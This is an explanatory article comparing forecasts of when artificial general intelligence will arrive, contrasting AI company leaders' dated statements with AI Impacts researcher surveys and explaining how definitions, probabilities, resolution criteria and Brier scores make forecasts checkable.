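# When will AGI arrive? Company leaders' forecasts compared with expert surveys and forecasting methods

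## What a forecast of AGI must state before it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Heads of AI companies, academic survey teams, forecasting websites and independent modellers all publish dates for its arrival, and these dates are decades apart. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said he expects AGI within two to three years. The interview ran in the Wall Street Journal's magazine and in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. A month earlier AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had published its latest survey of AI researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the researchers gave "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by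 2042.

One of these forecasts may turn out to be wrong by more than a decade, but comparing the two numbers can't establish that. Hassabis was forecasting a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, while the researchers were forecasting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers also answered in December 2024, almost two years before his interview, and only they gave probabilities.

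### The five parts

Checking an AGI forecast requires five things from the forecaster: the event, the level of human performance the machine must reach, the date, the probability, and a judge to decide whether the event has happened. AGI forecasts rarely include all five.

Narrower forecasts sometimes state everything needed to check them. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts, asked when an AI model will reach 80 percent success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the benchmark of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50 percent probability that this will happen in 2030 or earlier. The median superforecaster (a person with a record of accurate short-term forecasts)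 gives 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The 50 percent is how likely the forecaster thinks it is that a model will reach the 80 percent success rate by the given year. The question covers only software, so a system could reach that rate and still be unable to do other work, such as negotiating a lease.

A forecast of AGI must first state which event it predicts, because even the same term can have different definitions. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a wording that also appears in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. "Every task" includes physical work such as roofing and surgery as well as accounting. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used HLMI to mean AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that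 participants in its forecasting survey had a median of 2030. The narrower definition probably explains some of the gap between that date and AI Impacts' median of 2042. Some of the gap probably also comes from who answered, since AI Impacts invites published researchers and the AI Futures Project accepts anyone who fills in its online form. It is impossible to tell from the two medians alone how much each difference contributes.

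The threshold can shift under a fixed label too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, define HLMI in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task. In their second chapter HLMI means machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A machine could meet the second standard long before the first. (By the RAND team's own account, language models drafted most of the prose and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its figures are safer taken from the papers it cites.)

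Human-level performance can mean very different thresholds. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how language models handle text-based job tasks. It projects that, if recent trends persist, models will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030. Hassabis set a much higher threshold in January 2026. According to a transcription by the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he asked for a system that could come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and that also had the bodily control of elite athletes. Many people probably have in mind a threshold between these two, that of a competent professional in each field.

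A forecast of "two to three years" can be checked only if someone records when the speaker made it. Counted from October 2026, it means late 2028 to late 2029, and the text of Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives 2028 or 2029. The headline gives only the early end of the range and says "could" where Hassabis expects. A range also leaves unclear whether an arrival before it begins would count as correct. For a survey, the date to record is when people answered, which for the 2042 figure was 21 months before publication.

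A forecast must also state who will judge whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least at the level of a well-trained person, including work outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent answered that AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. The first group is only about 23 people, so its exact share means little. But the researchers disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived even though they were all given the same definition. Because of such disagreements, forecasting platforms write resolution criteria, which specify how to decide whether a forecast event has happened and who decides.

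What a forecast means depends on who will judge the outcome. For one question, the Forecasting Research Institute made its own expert panel the judge. It asked the experts what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this as a plain probability and later restored the wording of the question, as a commenter noted under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. An expert could answer 23 percent while being sure that most panelists won't choose "rapid", so the figure can't be read as a 23 percent chance of that scenario.

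### The 50 percent year

The 50 percent year is the year by which a forecaster or group thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is one point on a curve that starts near zero and climbs towards the chance the forecaster gives the event of ever happening. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives two points on the curve from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered: a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A journalist could accurately have reported the same answers as "as early as 2027" or "not until the 2040s".

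Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three points, then combine these into the group curve. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps take judgement. A survey's 50 percent year therefore depends to some extent on the analysts' statistical choices as well as on the researchers' answers.

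Now consider "within five years". Hassabis has said on a podcast that he sees a "very good chance" of AGI in that time, as The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports. One listener will hear 60 percent in that phrase and another 90, and plenty of similar statements contain no hint of a probability. A small calculation shows how much hangs on the missing number. Assume that in every year in which AGI has not yet arrived, the chance that it arrives is the same, *h*. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*, and it reaches 50 percent when *t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*). Counting from October 2026:

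| Chance of AGI within five years | Chance in each year (*h*) | 50 percent year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.1 percent | 2059 |
| 20 percent | 4.4 percent | 2042 |
| 50 percent | 12.9 percent | 2031 |
| 90 percent | 36.9 percent | 2028 |

The constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, and a curve of another shape would change the dates. In the second row, a person who gives AGI a 20 percent chance within five years reaches 50 percent in 2042, the same year as the researchers, and could still truthfully say "AGI could be here within five years". The disagreement with Hassabis remains, because he said that he *expects* AGI in two to three years, and people who expect something usually think it more likely than not. If he meant that, his 50 percent year is 2029 at the latest.

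The most likely year for AGI to arrive can also differ from the median year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to 2026, 15 percent to 2027, 12 percent to 2028, 9 percent to 2029 and 6 percent to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent.

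### Capability, deployment and economic change

People can also seem to disagree about a date because they are forecasting different stages in a technology's development and use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. In the first, a system with the capability exists, quite possibly only inside the company that built it. In the second, widely used products and everyday workflows include it. In the third, it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

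The length of the gaps is uncertain. The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after firms first adopted electric power. RAND takes this from Paul David's 1990 study of the dynamo and from later work. Software spreads faster than wiring, and RAND's counterexample is ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure measures only deployment, not output per worker. Companies may also keep a capable system to themselves for legal or strategic reasons, which could make even the first gap long.

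Some forecasters already treat AI's economic effects as a separate question. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters who expected significant advances in capability by 2030. They expected growth at rates last seen around the Second World War, with a smaller share of people in the labour force, only under the fastest scenarios. Turning a forecast of capability into a forecast about jobs requires further assumptions. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, traces many disagreements among economists to one such assumption, whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cost-effectively than people.

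The RAND report puts one forecast in the wrong stage. AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labor, a milestone that Sarma and colleagues say requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question, as Grace and colleagues put it, is when all occupations will be fully *automatable*, meaning that machines could do the work whether or not any employer has installed them. So both of the survey's questions are about capability. In the latest round, the 50 percent year for this second question was 2098, according to Portfolio. If the respondents took the question as written, slow adoption can't explain the 56 years between that and 2042.

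### One sentence, three forecasts

Suppose a company leader says "AGI in three to five years" on 7 October 2026, which was roughly Hassabis's position earlier that year. On a generous reading, an early arrival counts and the deadline is 7 October 2031. The forecast could still mean any of the following, with thresholds and probabilities invented for this example.

1. By the deadline some company will have a model, released or not, that completes 95 percent of a fixed sample of text-based office tasks at a quality that experienced workers call minimally sufficient. Probability: 80 percent. Judge: workers whom an outside evaluator hires, and who don't know whether a person or a machine did each task.
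2. By the deadline a single system will have matched the best human specialists in every cognitive field, and will have produced a new physical theory of the first rank. Probability: 50 percent. Judge: a panel that national science academies appoint, voting by two-thirds majority.
3. By the deadline output per hour in the United States will have grown by more than 5 percent a year for two years running, with AI as the main cause. Probability: 30 percent. Judge: official statistics for the growth rate, and a named group of economists for the cause.

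Suppose that on the forecast date, one laboratory has a model that passes 97 percent of the office tasks but has not released it because of concerns about misuse. The model explains physics well but has proposed no theory that the panel thinks worth a vote, and output per hour is growing at 2 percent. The first forecast has come true and the other two have failed. Without getting any fact wrong, the company leader could cite the model to claim to have been right, and a critic could cite the panel or the growth figures to claim that the leader was wrong.

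The probabilities allow a finer check than marking each forecast true or false. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, the second 0.25 and the third 0.09. If the leader had put 95 percent on the second, it would have scored 0.90. One score is weak evidence about a forecaster, since unlikely things do happen, but a long run of scores distinguishes careful forecasters from overconfident ones. The leader's original sentence can't be scored this way.

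## What company leaders predict, and what they mean by AGI

Company leaders usually give a date for AGI and, if an interviewer presses them, a definition. They rarely attach a probability, and they almost never say who would decide whether the forecast came true. Their definitions differ so much that two of these leaders say AGI already exists, while a third, who works with comparable systems, expects it in two or three years.

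Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*. In September, Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, ended a press briefing on its new model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Fried's (2026) *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A week earlier, TIME had published Heath's (2026) interviews with OpenAI's leaders, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. In them, chief executive Sam Altman estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

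Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body but can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies. Amodei wrote that such a system could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

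In interviews, Amodei uses a looser description. At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected AI that outdoes nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That means between January 2027 and January 2028. NDTV reports his view as not much later than 2027, and Fortune, in September 2025, as "by 2027". All three reports probably draw on the same round of interviews, and Fortune's omits the hedge.

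Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, forecasts AI smarter than the smartest human. In 2024, NDTV quoted him as expecting it "probably next year, within two years", and by September 2025 Fortune reported his date as 2026. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, talks more about artificial superintelligence, which he describes as 10,000 times smarter than a human. He told a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that it would exist by 2035. There is no agreed way to measure "10,000 times smarter", so it is hard to tell what would prove his forecast wrong.

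| Speaker and date | Forecast | Implied year | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Free Press Journal |
| Brockman, September 2026 | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Already here | None; users decide | Fried |
| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI will declare AGI internally by December | 2026 | None reported | Latent Space |
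| Huang, March 2026 | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Already here | Starts, grows and runs a company worth over $1 billion (the interviewer's wording) | NDTV |
| Musk, September 2025 | By next year | 2026 | Smarter than the smartest human | Fortune |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Two to three years | 2027 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Free Press Journal |
| Son, October 2024 | By 2035 | 2035 | 10,000 times smarter than a human | Riyadh talk |

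None of these statements includes a numerical probability. Apart from Son's, the dates all fall between 2026 and 2029, but the leaders define AGI differently, as the fourth column shows. Confirming Huang's forecast, for example, would take quite different evidence from confirming Musk's.

### How Hassabis moved his date

Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind day to day until August 2026, when he became its chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He has predicted when AGI will arrive many times and has revised his forecasts. In a 2025 interview, he put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at perhaps 50 percent, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, a Turkish news report.

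| When | What he said | Implied years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Perhaps 50 percent within five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Yeniçağ |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026, after Google's developer conference | 2029 or 2030 | 2029 or 2030 | NDTV |
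| About ten days after the conference | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |

He revised his forecast most between January and May, from a range whose midpoint was the summer of 2033 to a forecast centred on 2030. In October he brought it forward by roughly another year, to the spring of 2029. The Wall Street Journal's profile compared the October figure with an earlier one of three to five years. Free Press Journal calls the exact trajectory disputed, because other outlets cite longer ranges from earlier in the year. The accounts are consistent if "three to five years" was the May forecast, since 2029 to 2031 was about that far away at the time.

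In the April interview, Hassabis said his view hadn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, and that "we're pretty much on track", as The Decoder reported. Legg's prediction points to 2030. But the range Hassabis gave in January began in 2031, and by October his forecast was earlier than Legg's.

His clearest reason for the shorter forecast is the progress of agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Tom's Guide, he told the news site Axios in May that today's agents were essentially a practice run for AGI. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to pay attention.

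Hassabis's list of missing abilities has changed much less than his forecast date. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. One was continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after its initial training. He said nobody had solved this yet. He also wanted better long-term reasoning and planning, and memory that keeps only what is important, as the brain does. He said scaling up existing methods might be enough, but that if pushed, he would bet on needing the breakthroughs.

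In April he again listed continual learning, planning and memory, and added consistency. He said current systems are "jagged intelligences" that do brilliantly when a user phrases a question one way but fail at something elementary when the user phrases it slightly differently. He also said that scaling was still producing gains, but that they were a bit smaller than at the start.

Within four months of January the forecast had moved by about three years, while the list of unsolved problems stayed nearly the same. DeepMind may have made unpublished progress on those problems, or Hassabis may have come to think that existing methods will solve them. His public remarks fit either explanation. It is harder to explain why the range spanned five years in January and only one in October. The timing of research breakthroughs is hard to predict, so a forecaster who still expects to need one or two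 would normally keep a wide range.

A change in Hassabis's definition of AGI could also explain part of the shift. His January definition included athletic ability, and he said robotics was still "way off" that level. Free Press Journal's account of the October profile defines AGI as human-level cognition and doesn't mention physical ability. He may have dropped the physical requirement, in which case the two dates are for different events. Otherwise, the October forecast requires robots to improve enormously by 2029.

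Critics dispute the shorter forecast on technical grounds. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told NDTV that transformers, the design behind today's language models, can't by themselves reproduce realistic human behaviour, and that the supply of original training data is shrinking as AI-generated text mixes into it. In January, Hassabis had granted "some truth" to the worry about data, but he saw plenty of room for progress with existing data, designs and techniques. Marcus accepts the January definition and expects no AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos.

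### OpenAI's claim to have arrived

Altman has treated AGI as a fairly modest milestone for some time. In December 2024, Heath reported Altman's guess that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Altman said the world would go on in mostly the same way, and that a long period of further progress would separate AGI from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

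Altman's other statements concern several different events. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people can't, Fortune reported. At a summit in India in February 2026 he predicted superintelligence within two years. NDTV reports this as a forecast of AGI by 2028, although Altman has elsewhere placed superintelligence well after AGI. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). The singularity usually means the point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Treating all of these statements as AGI forecasts would produce a sequence that jumps from 2030 to 2028 to the present, and would show little about how his view of any one event had changed.

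Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but took this back a few days later, calling it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would still require many medium-sized breakthroughs, though probably not a big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short item in The Verge, reports the exchange.

Unusually, Altman controls the outcome of his forecast to TIME, because he was predicting what his own company would declare about a system that outsiders might not be able to examine. Days before the Astra launch, he also asked listeners of the Sources podcast not to take the word "AGI" too seriously. He called it "at best" a very poorly defined term and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. The remark appears in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model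 release*, a repost of the Guardian's report. The two views are consistent, but together they make the December date a forecast about OpenAI's choice of words as much as about its technology.

At Davos, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone could agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI and was moving on to superintelligence. "No, absolutely not," Hassabis replied, in Marcus's transcription, and said that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. He and Altman may therefore not disagree about how fast the technology is moving, even though their dates are two or three years apart. A person could expect OpenAI to announce AGI in 2026 and still not expect a system that meets Hassabis's definition until 2029.

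Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch ranged from tentative to firm. In his most cautious remark, he imagined looking back in a couple of years and deciding that AGI had arrived at "about this time", perhaps with this model. He also said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. His firmest remark, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, was "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Fortune (2026), he said that he had once expected a single big moment, but that AGI had come in bits and pieces.

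An earlier remark helps to explain why Brockman chose this model. During Musk and Altman's court battle over OpenAI, he said that AI was 80 percent of the way to AGI, as The Verge noted in *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. The figure describes progress, not a probability. In his account, the models were smart and capable, and the missing part was that they were "not fully connected to the world". Astra's main new ability is operating ordinary software through the screen, as a person would, whereas earlier models needed engineers to build a special link to each program. Someone who thought connection was the missing fifth could reasonably conclude that Astra had supplied much of it, but Astra would not change the mind of someone who thought the missing part was continual learning.

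Brockman came closest to a claim that others could check in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), which was recorded before the launch. He said that either the previous model, Astra itself or the next model would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, a Chinese account of the conversation by 卜. In the Cybernews poll, taken a month after Astra came out, fewer than a quarter of the researchers said AGI already existed. Researchers may be stricter than most people, and Brockman's claim allows for one more model, so the poll doesn't refute him, but it gives him little support so far.

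The leaders also disagree about how to reach AGI. In the spring of 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they can go all the way to AGI. Altman expected to need medium-sized breakthroughs, and Hassabis one or two large ones. All three think that large models trained on huge quantities of data will be at least a central part of AGI. They disagree about how much else it needs, and would still disagree if they all defined AGI the same way.

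OpenAI's leaders have since talked more about what comes after AGI. On 30 November 2026 the company published an essay, credited to OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, that argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The next day, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed". Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports both statements and no announcement of AGI, with 30 days left before the deadline in Altman's forecast to TIME.

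### Huang's billion-dollar company

Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI" in answer to a question that used Fridman's definition of AGI. Fridman had defined it as a system that could do Huang's job, which meant starting, growing and running a company worth more than a billion dollars. When Fridman asked how far away that was, Huang said, "I think it's now."

His example was OpenClaw, a popular open-source platform for AI agents. He said he wouldn't be surprised if somebody used it to create a digital influencer or a small social app that became an instant success. He added that many people use such products for a couple of months and then lose interest. NDTV quotes him as saying the chance that 100,000 such agents would build Nvidia was "zero per cent".

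Huang's example is much weaker than Fridman's definition, which required a system that starts, grows and runs a company. An app that goes viral and fades within a few months may briefly be worth a great deal, but creating one is not running a company the way a chief executive does. Huang also named no agent that had done even this, so he was only claiming that it is possible with present tools.

Huang's second answer, that 100,000 agents would have zero chance of building Nvidia, implies that AGI hasn't arrived by the more usual definition. Under that definition, each agent could match a skilled person at most cognitive work, and a workforce that size with a few decades to try would surely have some chance, however small. His first answer can still be fairly defended, because almost no group of people, however able, would manage to build Nvidia, so failing to build it doesn't show that a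 system is below human level.

He was more careful in August, when he said on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks", according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that the industry hadn't agreed on what intelligence is, let alone on how to measure AGI. "For many tasks" is a strange qualifier, since the G stands for general and even narrow tools such as calculators surpass people at some tasks. His claim may have been narrower than in March because company lawyers pay close attention to what executives tell investors, or because the questioner on the call hadn't offered Fridman's definition.

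On the same call, Huang said Nvidia might soon have about 40,000 human employees alongside 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones. This prediction is more informative about his expectations than his podcast remarks, because it shows that he expects Nvidia to still employ people when digital workers outnumber them by at least ten to one.

### Contracts, filings and internal targets

For several years OpenAI had a financial stake in when it reached AGI, because its agreement with Microsoft, an early investor, required it to share revenue until it was judged to have done so. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the 2023 version tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms so that payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal.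 Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical commentary, describes this history and puts Brockman's welcome to the AGI era 129 days after the new terms. Brockman told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Tech Trenches finds the order of events suspicious, but OpenAI's incentives were mixed. Under the old terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI because its payments would have stopped, yet it declared the era only after that gain had disappeared. But an earlier declaration would have given Microsoft every reason to dispute it, perhaps in court, with the profit figure as evidence. In September 2026, Brockman could say "we're there" without reducing OpenAI's revenue-share payments or giving anyone grounds to contest the claim. The statement had fewer consequences by then, so outsiders can infer less from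 it. Tech Trenches is more convincing when it objects that OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and that the launch materials did not show that Astra meets that definition.

A public share offering would make a company's forecasts legally riskier. In the United States, a company going public has to file a prospectus, and investors can sue over material misstatements in it. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those made in initial public offerings. 新智元 expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027. If OpenAI's prospectus said it had achieved AGI, or gave a date for it, the company's lawyers would probably insist on a definition and a long list of risks. That passage would deserve more weight than anything in the table above.

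In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposes that developers prove their safeguards before passing successive thresholds of capability. The company favours measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It does not propose AGI as the yardstick. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and says it will publish its own progress on the measure. Perplexity can't show whether a system could do a lawyer's job, but two engineers who test the same model on the same text will get the same number, and none of the AGI definitions in the table can be applied nearly as consistently.

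In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company aimed to build a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, The Decoder reported at the time. He described the second system as able to carry out larger research projects on its own. OpenAI attached no probability to either target, and a target differs from a forecast because a company may aim for a date that it has less than an even chance of meeting. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its targets. In August 2026 Pachocki said that Astra, then unreleased, was the intern he had promised, according to Latent Space.

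Even so, the 2028 target is more informative than most of the interviews, because it names an event and a month and the company plans its research around it. It also helps clarify what Altman means by AGI, which he left undefined. He expected OpenAI to declare AGI by December 2026, 15 months before the date by which the company aims to have a system that can do its researchers' work unaided. If both dates are sincere, the system Altman would call AGI may still be unable to replace OpenAI's researchers. Such a system could meet a definition that requires only *most* cognitive work, because research is a small part of what people do, but it would not meet Hassabis's definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities.

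## Surveys of AI researchers

Unlike most company leaders, the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys give probabilities for an event that the survey defines in writing. AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. The dates of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation come from the 2024 round.

### How the survey arrives at a date

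AI Impacts invites to its survey people who published in the previous year at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal), though in 2022 it used only two of the conferences and invited a random half of their authors. For the October 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Some 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15 percent) answered. Respondents could claim $50, because payment had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

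The survey software randomly assigns each researcher some of the questions. The 2023 survey received 1,714 usable answers about HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 774 about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires the same for every occupation. Both questions exclude any part of the work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

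The software also decides at random how a researcher must express the forecast. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half get fixed years and state the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones the last interval is 50 years. The 40 began as a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.)

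The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, choosing the curve's two adjustable numbers so that it comes as close as possible to the three points. They then average the individual curves' probabilities for each year to get the group's curve.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90, 25 and 5 percent, and the chance by 2060 at 99, 60 and 15 percent. The averages are 40 and 58 percent, so the average reaches 50 percent in about 2051. The confident optimist pulls the 2040 average above the middle researcher's 25 percent, and the confident sceptic pulls the 2060 average slightly below the middle researcher's 60 percent. The real survey data follow the same pattern, and sceptics can delay the date when the average reaches high probabilities by centuries.

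A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98 percent. Such errors badly misstate some individuals' beliefs, but the group's forecast hardly changed when he used curves that match all three points.

### Four rounds

The figures below for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The "years away" columns show the 50 percent year minus the survey year.

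| Answers collected | HLMI, 50 percent year | Years away | FAOL, 50 percent year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Portfolio, whose figures come from the newest paper, gives 2059 for the 2022 round. Analyzing the same answers slightly differently could easily produce a one-year difference.

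The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months. The survey's expansion to six venues does not seem to explain the 13-year shift. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents had published at the two conferences used in 2022, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among researchers who had answered with fixed probabilities, and found a difference that chance would very rarely produce (*p* = 0.0001).

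Forecasts of when AI will manage specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 such tasks came forward and those for 11 moved back, with an average shift of one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates could not come forward by much. Even so, a 13-year revision for "every task" is surprisingly large compared with one year for the listed tasks. Respondents may have changed their general impression of the field more than their view of any particular obstacle.

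The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, two years earlier than the 2022 group's date for the same chance. They gave FAOL a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2037. If HLMI arrived in 2027, that would not show their forecast was badly wrong, since events with a 10 percent chance happen fairly often.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including attendees of a conference on AGI and a group of the most cited AI authors. It asked when machines would match a typical person in most professions, which is an easier event than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040 among the conference attendees, 2050 among the most cited authors and 2040 across all respondents. Because the questions differ, treating this survey as part of the AI Impacts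 series would make it look as if researchers' forecasts had moved two decades later by 2016 and then moved back. By 2024, researchers were giving about the same date for the harder event as the earlier respondents had given for the easier one.

### How much individual researchers disagree

Individual researchers disagree widely about the 50 percent year. Adamczewski looked at the raw answers from 2023, before curves were fitted to them. Among researchers asked how long it would take for HLMI to have a 50 percent chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years (2043). But 15 percent said seven years or less (2030 at the latest), and another 15 percent said 50 years or more (2073 or later).

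In the autumn of 2023, about one AI researcher in seven already saw at least a 50 percent chance of reaching the survey's milestone by 2030. Their dates were close to those of the company leaders, even though the milestone includes physical work, which several of the leaders leave out. The researchers disagree among themselves by more than the gap between Hassabis's date and the survey's, so it is misleading to describe the disagreement over AGI as one between companies and academic researchers.

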